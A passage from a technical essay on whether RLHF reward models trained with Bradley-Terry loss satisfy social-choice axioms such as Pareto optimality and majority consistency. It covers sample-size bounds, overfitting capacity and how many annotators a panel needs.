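For step 4, Hollender and Kraiczy mix θ with x and adjust the proportions until the result has the same length as θ. Reflecting θ in the plane perpendicular to x also works. In the example, x is (0, 1), so the reflection turns (1, −0.5) into (1, 0.5), which has the same length. The dot product with the voters' weights rises from 1.5 to 2.5 for one voter and from 0 to 2 for the other.

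For Bradley-Terry, PO follows more directly from the gradient in the paper's appendix. At the minimum, the sum of the directions weighted by predicted votes equals the sum weighted by actual votes. Because the data are symmetric, the predicted sum points along θ, and each voter contributes a vector along her own weights to the actual sum. The best reward therefore points along the average of the voters' weight vectors, each rescaled to length 1. This average gives no voter a negative coefficient, so the reward satisfies PO. For the two voters in the example, the reward would point along (1, 1).

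### Lengths and directions in real data

Real comparisons vary in length. The theorem still holds if the lengths are bounded and follow the same distribution for every direction and every voter. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Bradley-Terry training can violate PO when differences tend to be longer in some directions than in others, even if the directions are spread perfectly evenly.

The proof uses two features, differences whose lengths trace an ellipse, and two nearly opposite groups of voters. Suppose vertical differences are twice as long as horizontal ones. Sixty percent of the votes come from voters pointing at 45°, and the rest from voters pointing at 224°, one degree short of the exact opposite. The two groups agree only on a range of directions one degree wide. The best-fitting reward points at about 40° and ranks every comparison in that range against both groups. Long vertical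 differences produce large reward gaps even when the vertical feature has a small weight, so the fit lowers that weight, which turns the reward away from the range where the groups agree.

Every unanimous preference loses in this case, yet the violation rate is only about 0.6%, because so few pairs are unanimous.

Developers can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. This leaves every linear voter's choices unchanged. However, if people vote less consistently on small differences, the rescaled loss no longer accounts for that.

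Evening out the directions is harder. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for imbalance with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They then suggest reweighting comparisons or collecting more. They leave open whether a developer could achieve PO with fewer, better-chosen comparisons.

In the two-feature example, adding two well-chosen comparisons fixes most of the problem. A linear reward that is right about two directions is also right about every direction between them. The original responses cover 0° to 45°, so getting them right guarantees only 45° of the 143.1° range that both voters favour. Adding one pair with the difference (1, −0.4) and another with (−0.4, 1) raises the guarantee to at least 133.6° for any reward that gets all five comparisons right. Unlimited Bradley-Terry training also ends up pointing along (1, 1) instead of (1, 0).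 The new pairs help because they are near the edge of the voters' agreement, but that is also where a real annotator is most likely to misjudge, since one of the two voters values the difference at only 0.2.

A dataset also contains finitely many comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy give no bound on how many randomly drawn comparisons would be enough, and name this as a next step. When there are fewer voters than features, a bound for exact PO seems unattainable. If we add a third feature that neither voter cares about, such as the number of bullet points, the only rewards that satisfy exact PO give it a weight of exactly zero, and a weight fitted to a random sample will almost never be exactly zero.

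A stray weight of 0.01 on the number of bullet points is enough to break the axiom. Under the reward (1, 1, 0.01), a response that gains 0.001 in both accuracy and clarity but has one bullet point fewer scores lower, although both voters slightly prefer it. If all directions are equally likely, this reward reverses the voters' preference in about 3 of every 100,000 directions on which they agree. If the stray weight grows to 1.41, the length of the rest of the vector, the reward reverses 21% of them. Both rewards fail the axiom because it is all-or-nothing, but a violation rate distinguishes them.

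A margin, like the one in Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity, would also help, because the reward (1, 1, 0.01) correctly ranks every difference of length 1 that both voters value at more than 0.015.

### Should a bare majority decide?

Loss-based training fails PMC over the embedding space even with perfectly even data. Hollender and Kraiczy show this with two groups, one that cares only about accuracy and another that cares only about clarity. If the accuracy group has 51% of the vote, PMC requires the reward (1, 0), which gives clarity no weight. If its share falls to 49%, PMC requires (0, 1). Minimizing the loss cannot produce this jump, because the best reward weights the features equally at an even split and, for strictly convex losses, changes smoothly as the shares change. For Bradley-Terry, it moves from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) when the accuracy group's share falls from 51%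 to 49%.

This jump is why Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that PMC is always desirable. The averaged reward divides the disputed pairs between the camps roughly in proportion to their votes. The accuracy camp wins 51.3% of the disputed directions with 51% of the votes and 62.6% with 60%, whereas under PMC it would win all of them with 51%.

Proportional division is harder to defend on individual pairs. With a 70 to 30 split, the averaged reward ranks pairs against the majority's preference on about 26% of the disputed directions. Nasipuri and colleagues consider it obvious that the final ranking should respect majority preferences, and give no further argument.

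One argument for respecting majorities is that it discourages misreporting. Suppose one voter cares only about accuracy, another cares only about clarity, and the model always returns the higher-scoring response. The averaged reward points 45° from each voter's preference. If the accuracy voter answers as though she disliked clarity, she can pull it to 22.5° from her real preference. Under PMC, a camp that already has a majority gains nothing by lying, and the minority cannot change the result. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a related result. If a mechanism settles each query by a vote, and more support for an option never counts against it, nobody benefits from misreporting. Majority voting on each query meets these conditions.

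But counting how many people prefer each option ignores how strongly they prefer it. Wojtowicz and colleagues also study a rule that lets a randomly drawn person decide. They show that it can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare when a few people feel strongly and almost everyone else leans weakly the other way. Majority rule would do even worse, because the minority with strong preferences would never get to decide. That pattern did not arise in their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and responses from language models.

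An and colleagues treat the choice of voting rule as a design decision. That seems right for majorities but not for PO, since few people would defend a reward that overrules everyone. Whether a reward should overrule 51% of annotators depends on the question, and overruling 90% needs a much stronger justification. PMC gives only a pass or a fail, whereas violation rates at several support thresholds would show a developer how often the reward overrules majorities of different sizes.

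### Voters who are not linear

The directional definitions require every voter's preferences to be linear in the features. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) describes this as the assumption that text embeddings are rich enough to express each user's preferences as a linear function. The usual motivation is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models encode some high-level concepts as directions in their internal representations. Hollender and Kraiczy find the assumption more realistic for a few written principles than for human annotators.

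Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that preferences need to be linear only in the chosen features. Someone who likes medium-length answers might have the utility 2L − L², where L is length. This is linear if the features include both length and its square. With length alone, increasing L by 1 improves the answer from 0 to 1 but worsens it from 1 to 2. This person then has no preferred direction, so the definition does not apply to her.

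The original pair-by-pair definition of PO still applies to such voters. A positively weighted sum of their utilities satisfies it everywhere, but a linear reward may be unable to express that sum. Weighted sums are also no longer the only rewards that satisfy PO, because any function that increases with every voter's utility does too. For smooth utilities, the weighted-sum characterisation holds only locally. At each response, the reward's gradient must be a combination of the voters' gradients with non-negative weights, and these weights can differ between responses.

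Data can sometimes refute linearity. Nasipuri and colleagues use Gordan's theorem to test whether any linear reward fits a set of required preferences. The test represents each preference as the winner's features minus the loser's. No linear reward fits if a weighted sum of these differences is zero, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. The fan of medium-length answers fails the test with two preferences, because the differences, +1 and −1, sum to zero. But Nasipuri and colleagues' result about small candidate sets also limits what the test can detect. With 768 features in general position, one person would have to rank at least 770 responses before her ranking could conflict with linearity, and annotators rank only a handful.

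In practice, a developer usually has to assume linearity without verifying it. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that if the features omit something people care about, their guarantees cover only the approximation, and they leave measuring the approximation error to future work.

### Every direction, or only those that occur in use

Embedding spaces contain many directions that will never match the difference between two real responses. If differences in accuracy and clarity always fall between 0° and 45° in deployment, as they did in training, the reward (1, −0.5) never makes a mistake. It may then seem pedantic to fail this reward for its mistake at 90°.

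Averages over all directions also depend on the units of each feature. The 37% in the opening example depends on treating one unit of clarity as comparable to one unit of accuracy. Suppose we record clarity in units a tenth as large, so that its numbers are ten times bigger, and adjust the weights to keep every score the same. The voters and the reward have not changed, but the reward now reverses 3% of the unanimous directions. With units ten times larger than the original, it reverses 92%. The meaning of "equally likely directions" depends on the units, and so does the theorem about even data, but whether a reward satisfies PO over the embedding space does not. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether an embedding space has any meaningful reference distribution.

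The responses that users receive are a less arbitrary basis for evaluation. Wojtowicz and colleagues define separate distributions for training and deployment queries, and evaluate a model only on the latter. In their framework, any part of the weight vector that is perpendicular to every difference between deployed responses has no effect, so the stray weight on bullet points would be harmless if those responses never differed in their bullet points. They acknowledge that developers may not know the deployment distribution. It can also shift once a language model starts searching for high-scoring responses.

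A frequency-weighted rate also gives little weight to rare failures, however serious, and better knowledge of the distribution would not fix this. If one pair in 10,000 involves dangerous medical advice and the reward reverses the unanimous preference on all such pairs, they add only 0.01 percentage points to the violation rate. PO over every direction treats these failures like any others. A developer who measures violations under the deployment distribution would therefore need to test rare, high-stakes comparisons separately.

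## How many comparisons are needed before the observed violation rate can be trusted

The violation rate on the training comparisons is usually lower than the rate on new comparisons, even when both come from the same source, because training chose the reward to fit the training comparisons, including their chance patterns.

Suppose a reward model reverses 10% of all unanimous pairs. The chance that it gets all 100 randomly chosen pairs right is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, so a perfect score on fresh pairs would be strong evidence that the true rate is lower. But suppose a developer scores 100,000 such models on the same 100 pairs and keeps the best one. If the models' mistakes are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one gets every pair right, in which case the developer sees a violation rate of 0% for a model whose true rate is 10%.

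The developer needs a guarantee that holds for every available reward at once, which statisticians call uniform convergence. For a list of M rewards, the chance that at least one with a true violation rate above ε shows no violations on N pairs is at most M(1 − ε)^N. With 100,000 rewards and 100 pairs, this bound is 5% at ε = 13.5%. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that a reward with no observed violations has a true violation rate of at most 13.5%, however they picked it from the list.

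A linear reward has infinitely many possible weight vectors, but many of them pick the same winners on any given set of comparisons, so we only need to count the different patterns of winners they can produce. With two features, a linear reward can produce all four patterns on two comparisons, but at most six of the eight patterns on three. The largest number of comparisons on which every pattern is possible is called the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, and it equals d for a linear reward with d features. Beyond d comparisons, the number of patterns grows only polynomially, while the chance that a bad reward gets every comparison right falls exponentially.

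### Qiu's bounds on average agreement

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) applies this theory to votes in which nobody can ask every person about every issue. An issue with two possible answers corresponds to a prompt with two responses. Each observation is a random person's opinion on a random issue. An aggregation method then answers every issue by choosing from a limited set of allowed combinations of answers. For a reward model, these are the combinations of winners that some reward in its class can produce.

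The theorem concerns average agreement, which is the chance that the reward's choice on a random issue matches a random person's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed and true agreement differ by at most ε for every reward in the class, provided that the number of observations n satisfies

n ≥ (c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where V is the VC dimension and c is a constant that Qiu does not specify.

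The classical theorem assumes that each issue has one correct answer, but people disagree. Qiu handles this by making two copies of each issue, each with a different answer marked correct, and sampling each copy as often as people give its answer. The VC dimension stays the same because a reward must treat both copies of an issue alike, so it cannot label them in every possible way.

With 768 features, an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 109 million observations times c. Sharper standard versions replace V times the bracketed term with V + log(1/δ), which gives 7.7 million observations times a different constant. Either way, halving the error requires at least four times as much data.

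Qiu's majority vote method picks the reward that agrees with the most observed judgements. It follows from the theorem that this reward's true agreement is within 2ε of the best in the class, because the sample may overestimate the chosen reward's agreement by up to ε and underestimate the best reward's by up to ε. This corollary does not cover Bradley-Terry training, which minimises a different loss, but the theorem still applies to the reward that Bradley-Terry training produces because it covers every reward in the class.

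The other corollary covers scoring rules, which handle more than two responses by giving points for how closely the chosen ranking matches each person's ranking. If there are only I issues with m responses each, (c/ε²)(I · m log m + log(1/δ)) observations are enough to come within 2ε of the best average score. This version assumes nothing about how issues relate to each other, so the required sample grows with the number of issues and therefore the bound cannot cover an unlimited supply of new prompts. Qiu's more general theorem can, but it requires a measure of how easily the class fits random data.

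These results bound average agreement, not axiom violations, and the two can come apart. If some reward in the class sides with the majority on every pair, we can convert one into the other. Reversing a pair with population support p lowers agreement on that pair from p to 1 − p, a loss of 2p − 1. A reward within 2ε of the best agreement can therefore have a violation rate of at most

viol_t ≤ 2ε / (2t − 1).

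The bound is 2ε for unanimous pairs, 2.5ε at 90% support, and 20ε at 55% support, so it provides little protection for narrow majorities.

The conversion fails when no reward in the class matches every majority. The Kemeny rule maximises agreement, and Ge and colleagues showed that it can violate PO for linear rewards. When it does, a larger sample makes the developer more likely to find a reward that reverses a unanimous preference.

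### A bound for unanimous pairs

A direct bound for PO avoids this problem. Draw N independent pairs from the unanimous pairs in the population, and suppose a linear reward ranks all of them correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such reward reverses at most this share of unanimous pairs:

(2/N) · (d log₂(2eN/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

The derivation is standard and has four steps.

1. Imagine a second sample of N unanimous pairs. A reward with a true violation rate of ε probably reverses at least εN/2 of them.
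2. On all 2N pairs together, a linear reward can produce at most (2eN/d)^d patterns of correct and reversed pairs.
3. Take any pattern with εN/2 or more reversals and split the 2N pairs into two halves at random. The chance that every reversal lands in the second half is at most 2^(−εN/2).
4. Multiply the number of patterns by this chance, and by 2 because of the "probably" in step 1. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

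The table gives the bound at 95% confidence.

| Independent unanimous pairs | 50 features | 768 features | 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3,000** | 28% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| **30,000** | 3.9% | 40% | No guarantee |
| **100,000** | 1.4% | 15% | 58% |
| **1,000,000** | 0.17% | 2.0% | 8.5% |

At 3,000 pairs and 768 features, the formula gives 226%, which is uninformative. The result first drops below 100% at about 9,300 pairs. Only about a quarter of the pairs in the Habermas Machine data are unanimous. At that rate, collecting 100,000 unanimous pairs would take about 400,000 comparisons, each judged by a whole panel. The calculation also assumes that the panel's unanimity reflects the population's, which a small panel cannot establish.

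If a quarter of all pairs are unanimous, a bound of 2% among them corresponds to a violation rate of 0.5% among all pairs.

A reward with a few observed violations needs a different formula. A standard one bounds the true violation rate by r + 2√(rA) + 4A, where r is the observed rate and A is (d ln(2eN/d) + ln(4/δ))/N. If a reward with d = 768 features reversed 0.44% of N = 1,000,000 independent unanimous pairs, the formula would guarantee a true rate of at most 4.3%.

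The PO bound applies to any distribution of comparisons, including the evenly spread directions for which Hollender and Kraiczy leave sampling bounds to future work, but it requires a reward with no violations on the sample. Because it is a worst-case bound, the actual violation rate may be much lower.

### Pairs that share a prompt

A panel that ranks four responses to one prompt produces six comparisons, but they are not six independent observations. If the reward correctly ranks A above B and B above C, it must also rank A above C. The three adjacent comparisons in a ranking determine the other three. Even the adjacent ones are related, because they concern the same topic and come from the same people.

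The 3,000 comparisons from 500 questions therefore contain at most 500 independent units. To use the bound, a developer could keep one randomly chosen unanimous pair per prompt, which gives independent observations if the developer also sampled the prompts and panels independently. This slightly changes the violation rate being estimated, because every prompt with a unanimous pair now counts equally, however many such pairs it has. The whole Habermas Machine dataset has 2,710 panels, so even one pair from each would be far short of the 9,300 needed for any guarantee with 768 features.

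We can also keep all six pairs per prompt and count prompts instead of pairs. A reward then fails on a prompt if it reverses at least one unanimous pair there. Since 2N prompts contain at most 12N pairs, the (2eN/d) in the bound becomes (12eN/d). A linear reward with 768 features that never fails on 100,000 independent prompts then has a failure rate of at most 19% on new prompts. This bound is weaker than the 15% above, but it covers every unanimous pair on a prompt.

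### Can overfitting explain a low violation rate?

Nasipuri and colleagues fitted 768 weights to 500 questions, and the linear part of their LP3 method reversed only 1.39% of the preferences it was meant to respect. This low rate would be less impressive if the same method could fit random rankings almost as well.

Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem gives the answer for unrelated comparisons. Let C(p, d) be the number of winner patterns that a linear reward with d weights can produce on p comparisons. When we add another comparison, some existing patterns allow either winner and the rest allow only one. The number that allow either is C(p, d − 1), because the weights must then be able to give the new pair a tie, which uses up one degree of freedom. Hence C(p + 1, d) = C(p, d) + C(p, d − 1), and the solution is

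C(p, d) = 2 × the sum of (p − 1 choose k) for k from 0 to d − 1.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains that when the feature differences are in general position, a linear reward with d weights can match every pattern of winners across p comparisons if p ≤ d, and exactly half of the patterns if p = 2d. So if we pick the winners by coin flips, a linear reward with 768 weights can match all of them with probability at least one half for up to 1,536 comparisons. The probability drops sharply around that point, from above 99% at 1,436 comparisons to below 1% at 1,636.

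One pair from each of 500 questions gives 500 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights. With generic features, a linear reward could therefore match any set of winners on those pairs.

Cover's formula does not apply to the full set of 3,000 pairs, because the differences within a question are linearly dependent (A − B plus B − C equals A − C) and so are not in general position. *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) provides the geometry needed for complete rankings.

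The scores for K questions with four responses each form one point in a space with 4K dimensions. Linear rewards can produce only the points in a d-dimensional subspace. The points that give the required ranking on every question form a cone, meaning that multiplying all the scores by a positive number keeps a point inside it. A perfect fit exists if the subspace and the cone meet somewhere other than at zero.

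Amelunxen and colleagues assign every cone a "statistical dimension", which extends the ordinary dimension of a flat subspace. They prove that a randomly oriented subspace probably meets the cone if their dimensions add up to clearly more than the dimension of the whole space, and probably misses it if they add up to clearly less. For one order of four items, the cone's statistical dimension is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 25/12. Independent questions add their dimensions, so the threshold is

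d + 25K/12 = 4K, or K = 12d/23.

With 768 weights, this is 401 questions.

The theorem's explicit error allowance is wide at this size, so for 500 questions it shows only that the probability of a perfect fit is at most 42%. Amelunxen and colleagues also give an exact formula, based on how the cone's volume is distributed across dimensions. For four items, the weights on dimensions 1 to 4 are 6/24, 11/24, 6/24 and 1/24. A normal approximation to this formula puts the probability of a perfect fit at about 99% for 380 questions and 1% for 420.

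The 500-question fit is therefore about 25% above capacity, so no linear reward would perfectly fit random rankings of that many questions. But 1.39% is not a perfect fit either, and a method can leave few reversals just above capacity, though we can put rough limits on how few.

- A reward could fit 380 questions perfectly and do no better than chance on the other 120. It would reverse about 360 of the 3,000 pairs, or 12%.
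- The exact formula puts the chance of a perfect fit to 500 random rankings at about 4 in 10^25. Any set of 500 rankings has about 6 × 10^20 others within eight reversals. Multiplying these two numbers gives less than 1 in 1,000, so the best linear reward almost certainly reverses at least nine pairs, or 0.3%.

The best possible fit to random rankings reverses somewhere between 0.3% and 12% of pairs. LP3's rate of 1.39% lies in this range, so the capacity calculation cannot rule out that overfitting explains most of the result.

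The results with fewer features add to the suspicion that overfitting drives the violation rate. If it does, the rate should depend mainly on the number of questions per feature.

| Questions per feature | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 22.76% | 20.60% |
| **1** | 14.51% | 13.31% |
| **0.65** | Not tested | 1.39% |

The two columns nearly match, although one uses five times as much data. With 500 questions, going from 500 features to all 768 cut LP3's rate from 13.31% to 1.39%. Nasipuri and colleagues reduced the features by principal component analysis, which discards the directions with the least variation first. The last 268 directions probably don't contain most of what people care about, but they bring the number of weights much closer to what a perfect fit requires. With the same extra features, Bradley-Terry training improved only from 20.50% to 17.51%.

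A control that takes little compute could show how much of the fit is due to capacity. For each question, it randomly reassigns the four statements to the four positions in the ballots, using the same reassignment for all five people. This keeps every unanimous vote, narrow majority and cycle, but breaks the link between the statements' features and people's preferences. LP3 is then refit with the same settings, and the whole procedure is repeated perhaps 20 times.

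If the shuffled fits also reverse about 1.4% of preferences, the original figure is not evidence that the reward learned anything about people's preferences. If they reverse 10%, much of the original fit reflects a real pattern. Either way, a reward fitted to shuffled rankings would reverse about half the preferences on new shuffled questions, so the gap between 50% and its violation rate on the rankings used to fit it is entirely due to overfitting.

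The control resembles Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. Qiu's general theorem uses this measure. Suppose we take one pair per question, choose winners by coin flips, and find that the best reward still gets a share s of the pairs wrong. A standard bound on the true violation rate then adds 1 − 2s, plus a small sampling term, to the observed rate. With 500 pairs and 768 generic features, s is zero, so the bound adds 100 percentage points and gives no guarantee. A held-out test estimates the rate directly, and the number of pairs it needs does not depend on the number of features.

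### Axioms that hold with high probability

Even unlimited data would not let a method satisfy every reasonable axiom. Qiu shows this by restating the axioms for methods that see only a random sample. Each version allows a failure probability that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. (The paper prints the exponents without their minus signs.)

Probabilistic Pareto efficiency compares two allowed outcomes that differ only in how they order two responses, c and c′, to one prompt. If the whole population prefers c to c′, the method must almost never return the outcome that puts c′ above c. The outcomes must differ only in this way because the model may link different prompts. If every available reward ranks the responses to two prompts the same way, but the population unanimously wants opposite rankings for them, no method could satisfy both preferences.

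This condition makes the axiom much weaker than PO over all prompts. With enough prompts, any change to a linear reward's weights that flips one pair may flip others too. If so, no two allowed outcomes differ on just one pair, and the axiom requires nothing. Where the axiom does apply, convergence can be slow. If a prompt has a one in a million chance of appearing in each observation, a sample of 100,000 misses it about 90% of the time, leaving the method with no direct evidence about it.

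Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the order of c and c′ to depend only on how people compare those two. Qiu's weak probabilistic version applies when two populations have different preferences on one prompt but the same share of each prefers c to c′. The method must then almost always order c and c′ the same way for both populations.

Weak probabilistic convergence requires the method to settle on one order of c and c′ given enough data, unless the population is split exactly evenly. This need not be the order that the majority prefers.

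Qiu's weak impossibility theorem shows that when a prompt has at least three responses and every combination of rankings is allowed, no method satisfies all three axioms for every population. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal groups and has everyone within a group vote the same way. No pair of responses can tie, so convergence makes the method's output certain as the sample grows. Each group then acts like a single voter in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that any rule satisfying Pareto efficiency and independence makes one voter a dictator. But the method treats people as interchangeable, so no group can be a dictator.

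In the earlier example, three people rank the summaries A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Bradley-Terry training with free scores puts B above A. If the two people switch to B, A, C, nobody has changed their mind about A and B. But A now wins eight pairwise votes and B wins seven, so training puts A first. Collecting more votes from the same two populations would only make this failure of independence more certain.

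The strong theorem allows the model to restrict which combinations are possible, using what Qiu calls a privileged ordering. The order "c above c′" is privileged on a prompt if swapping the two in any allowed outcome that puts c′ above c gives another allowed outcome. For example, a jury may refuse to punish a $5,000 burglary more harshly than a $50,000 one. Making the recommendation for the smaller burglary more lenient never breaks this rule, but making it harsher might, so only the order that puts the more lenient recommendation first is privileged for that burglary.

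If the privileged orderings on some prompt form a cycle through at least three responses, no method can satisfy Pareto efficiency together with the strong versions of independence and convergence. These strong versions apply only to pairs of responses that the model can order either way. Because privileged orderings are transitive, the cycle lets the model order any two responses in it either way without changing anything else.

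The proof starts with two thirds of the population preferring u to v. If the method sides with the other third, a minority has prevailed against everyone else. Otherwise, the method ranks u above v, and we can introduce a third response, w:

| Share of the population | Ranking |
|---|---|
| **2/9** | u, v, w |
| **4/9** | w, u, v |
| **3/9** | v, w, u |

The two groups that prefer u to v still make up two thirds, so the method must rank u above v. It must then also rank either u above w, which only the 2/9 group wants, or w above v, which only the 4/9 group wants. Either way, less than half the population overrules everyone else. Pareto efficiency and independence then let that group impose any order on the three responses. This is a contradiction, because another group of the same size would have the same power and could want the opposite order.

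Qiu also proves a partial converse. If a pattern of privileged orderings has no such cycle, a method can satisfy all three axioms on at least one set of allowed outcomes with that pattern. Qiu leaves open whether this is true of every such set.

Bradley-Terry training with free scores keeps PO and gives up independence, so neither theorem makes violations of unanimous preferences unavoidable. The theorems also do not affect prompts with only two responses, where independence has no role. They are most relevant to very flexible models, which can reorder the responses to one prompt without changing their scores on other prompts.

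### Large neural reward models

The linear bound applies to a neural reward model if the developer chooses the features without using the comparisons and trains only the final layer. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) applies Cover's theorem to such fixed feature maps. Capacity depends on the number of features, not the length of the original input. When the mapped points are in general position and do not outnumber the features, a linear layer can produce every labelling. A reward model with 4,096 features could therefore match any choice of winners on 4,096 comparisons in general position.

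Most developers also adjust the network's internal weights, so the features themselves depend on the training comparisons. The relevant class then includes every reward function the whole network could have learned. If a network with 7 billion weights has a VC dimension of 7 billion, the PO bound stays above 100% until the developer has about 85 billion independent unanimous pairs. The network may still generalise well, because the bound has to cover the worst reward function that fits the data, and training may consistently find much better ones.

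Real text may also be simpler than the worst case. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that a linear rule can produce fewer labellings when the data are not in general position, although the exact number is harder to determine. If all feature differences, in training and in use, lay in a known 50-dimensional subspace, the 50-feature column of the earlier table would apply even to a model with 4,096 features. At 100,000 pairs, that would reduce the bound from 58% to 1.4%. The lower bound would not apply to embeddings that lie only approximately in such a subspace, because a reward model could still fit the training data through the small remaining differences.

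Counting weights can also hide the benefit of requiring one score per response. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a model that has this requirement with a more general one that estimates the preference on each pair separately. In its toy example, with K responses and the same number of annotations for every pair, the error bound for the separate estimates is larger by a factor of order √K, or roughly ten for 100 responses. The single-score model has the smaller bound because it estimates each response's score from all K − 1 pairs that include it. But the example assumes that scores can represent the true preferences, which is impossible when the population's majorities form a cycle.

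## Why a panel of annotators may not speak for the population

The bound for unanimous pairs in the previous section assumes that the developer knows which preferences the whole population shares. In practice, a developer sees a few votes per pair and has to infer the rest.

### What five matching votes show

Suppose five randomly chosen annotators all prefer y to y′. If a share q of the population disagrees with them, the chance of drawing five annotators who all prefer y is (1 − q)^5, which is about 5% when q is 45%. With 95% confidence, the developer can therefore rule out only dissent above 45%. Ruling out dissent above 5% takes 59 matching votes, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. For large panels, n matching votes rule out dissent above about 3/n.

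Waiting for complete agreement is also wasteful. If 2% of votes are misclicks, 59 annotators from a population in full agreement will all cast the same vote only 30% of the time. A developer can allow for a few dissenting votes by using a larger panel. The table shows how many annotators the developer needs for 95% confidence.

| Highest dissent in the population | No dissenting votes | One dissenting vote | Two dissenting votes |
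|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| **10%** | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| **5%** | 59 | 93 | 124 |

In the Habermas Machine data, panels of five were unanimous on roughly a quarter of the pairs. Panels would be unanimous about that often if every pair split the population 76 to 24, since 0.76^5 + 0.24^5 is about 25%. The data are therefore compatible with a population that is not close to unanimous on any pair.

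### Pareto optimality with a threshold

Collecting more votes lowers the bound on the share of people who dissent, but the bound reaches zero only when everyone has voted. To have a 95% chance of finding a lone dissenter, a developer would have to ask 95% of the population. Pareto optimality (PO) for a population therefore needs the threshold t from the violation rate viol_t, with t set below 1. This version requires the reward to rank a above b whenever at least a fraction t of people prefer a to b.

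Lowering the threshold from unanimity to a strong majority makes it possible for the preferences that meet it to conflict. Suppose k responses form a cycle in which each beats the next. Anyone with a consistent ranking disagrees with at least one of the k links, so the percentages of annotators who disagree with each link add up to at least 100%, and at least one link has 1/k or more of the annotators against it. A cycle of 90% majorities therefore needs at least ten responses to the same prompt. With four responses, no cycle is possible at any threshold above 75%.

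The guarantee for Bradley-Terry training with free scores weakens too. This training ranks responses by total votes, which protects unanimous preferences but not all large majorities. Suppose there are 11 responses, 90% of people rank *a* directly above *b*, and the other 10% rank *b* first and *a* last. Each person in the larger group gives *a* one more vote than *b*, while each person in the smaller group gives *b* ten more votes than *a*. Per 100 people, *a* gets 90 extra votes from the larger group and *b* gets 100 from the smaller one, so *b* gets the higher score. With *m* responses, free scores satisfy the thresholded axiom for every population only if *t* is above 1 − 1/*m*, which is 75% for four responses and 99% for a hundred.

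### Majorities that flip

Small panels are even less reliable about majorities. If 60% of the population prefers y, a panel of five favours y′ 31.7% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound for larger panels. If population support is p, the chance that a panel of n people fails to favour the more popular response is at most

exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²).

| Population support | Chance that a panel of five picks the wrong side | Annotators needed for 95% confidence (Hoeffding) |
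|---|---|---|
| **55%** | 40.7% | 600 |
| **60%** | 31.7% | 150 |
| **70%** | 16.3% | 38 |
| **80%** | 5.8% | 17 |
| **90%** | 0.9% | 10 |

To be 95% confident about 3,000 pairs at once, a developer has to divide the 5% failure probability among them. If every pair has at least 60% support, Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 550 annotators per pair, or 1.65 million votes. The inequality is conservative, and exact binomial calculations give about 65 annotators for one pair and 420 per pair for 3,000. Ordinary preference datasets have far fewer annotators per pair than either method requires.

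These errors change how we should read the in-sample results of Nasipuri and colleagues. Suppose each panel was drawn at random from the population. Given that a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, a reward that matched the population's majority on every pair would still contradict at least 12% of the non-unanimous panel majorities. (The minimum occurs when the population splits 76 to 24 on every pair.) The linear part of LP3 contradicted only 1.72% of them, so on roughly one non-unanimous pair in ten it must have matched the panel's majority when the population's majority was different. Some of the 22.71% that Bradley-Terry training reversed may likewise have been the panels' mistakes.

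### One label per pair

Many developers collect only one label for each pair, because a second would double the cost. They therefore never observe a majority, and if 60% of people prefer y, the single label disagrees with the majority 40% of the time.

A reward model can learn from pairs with only one label each by pooling information across pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss is a sum over votes, so the expected loss from one randomly chosen voter equals the average loss over the population. If one response is clearer than the other in each of 10,000 pairs, the 10,000 labels act like a large panel voting on clarity. For a fixed number of labels, spreading them over more pairs usually gives a more precise fit than collecting repeated votes on the same pairs.

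But this works only for differences that the features capture. Suppose most people want recipes laid out in a table and most people want song lyrics without one. If the features record whether a response contains a table but not what the prompt asks for, the labels partly cancel and the reward for tables ends up near zero. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of that average more precise, but it wouldn't separate the two preferences.

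Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that single labels help explain why RLHF works well despite failing the majority axioms. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of responses, possibly a different person for each pair. A response's vote total is then the number of other responses it beats. If the labels form a ranking of m responses, the totals run from m − 1 down to 0, and Bradley-Terry training with free scores recovers the ranking. The method therefore satisfies pairwise majority consistency (PMC). It also satisfies Condorcet consistency, which means that a response that beats every other one ranks first.

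Pareto optimality (PO) fails under the same assumption. If each pair of three responses has one label and the labels form a cycle, all three responses get equal scores, even though the vote on each pair is unanimous.

The "majority" in this theorem is the one collected label. To support the assumption, Xiao and colleagues cite a procedure from OpenAI in which a labeller ranks four to nine responses to a prompt. If one person ranks the whole list, satisfying PMC only means reproducing that person's ranking. If different people label the pairs, their labels may not match what the population wants. Four responses make six pairs. If 60% of the population agrees with the majority on each pair, the chance that six independent labels all match the population's majorities is 0.6^6, or 4.7%. With 80% agreement, it is 26%.

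The theorem also assumes that each prompt's responses can be scored independently of other prompts, but a reward model that generalises has to share information between prompts. In the news summary example, 60% of people prefer the short summary A to the full page B, 60% prefer A to the page with typos C, and everyone prefers B to C. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have three such summaries, with one random label per pair. A reward model that gives each kind of summary the same score across prompts is trained on about 1,400 votes for B, 1,200 for A and 400 for C. It ranks B above A even though the majority prefers A, just as it did when five people voted on every pair. Single labels therefore restore PMC only if the reward model shares no information between prompts.

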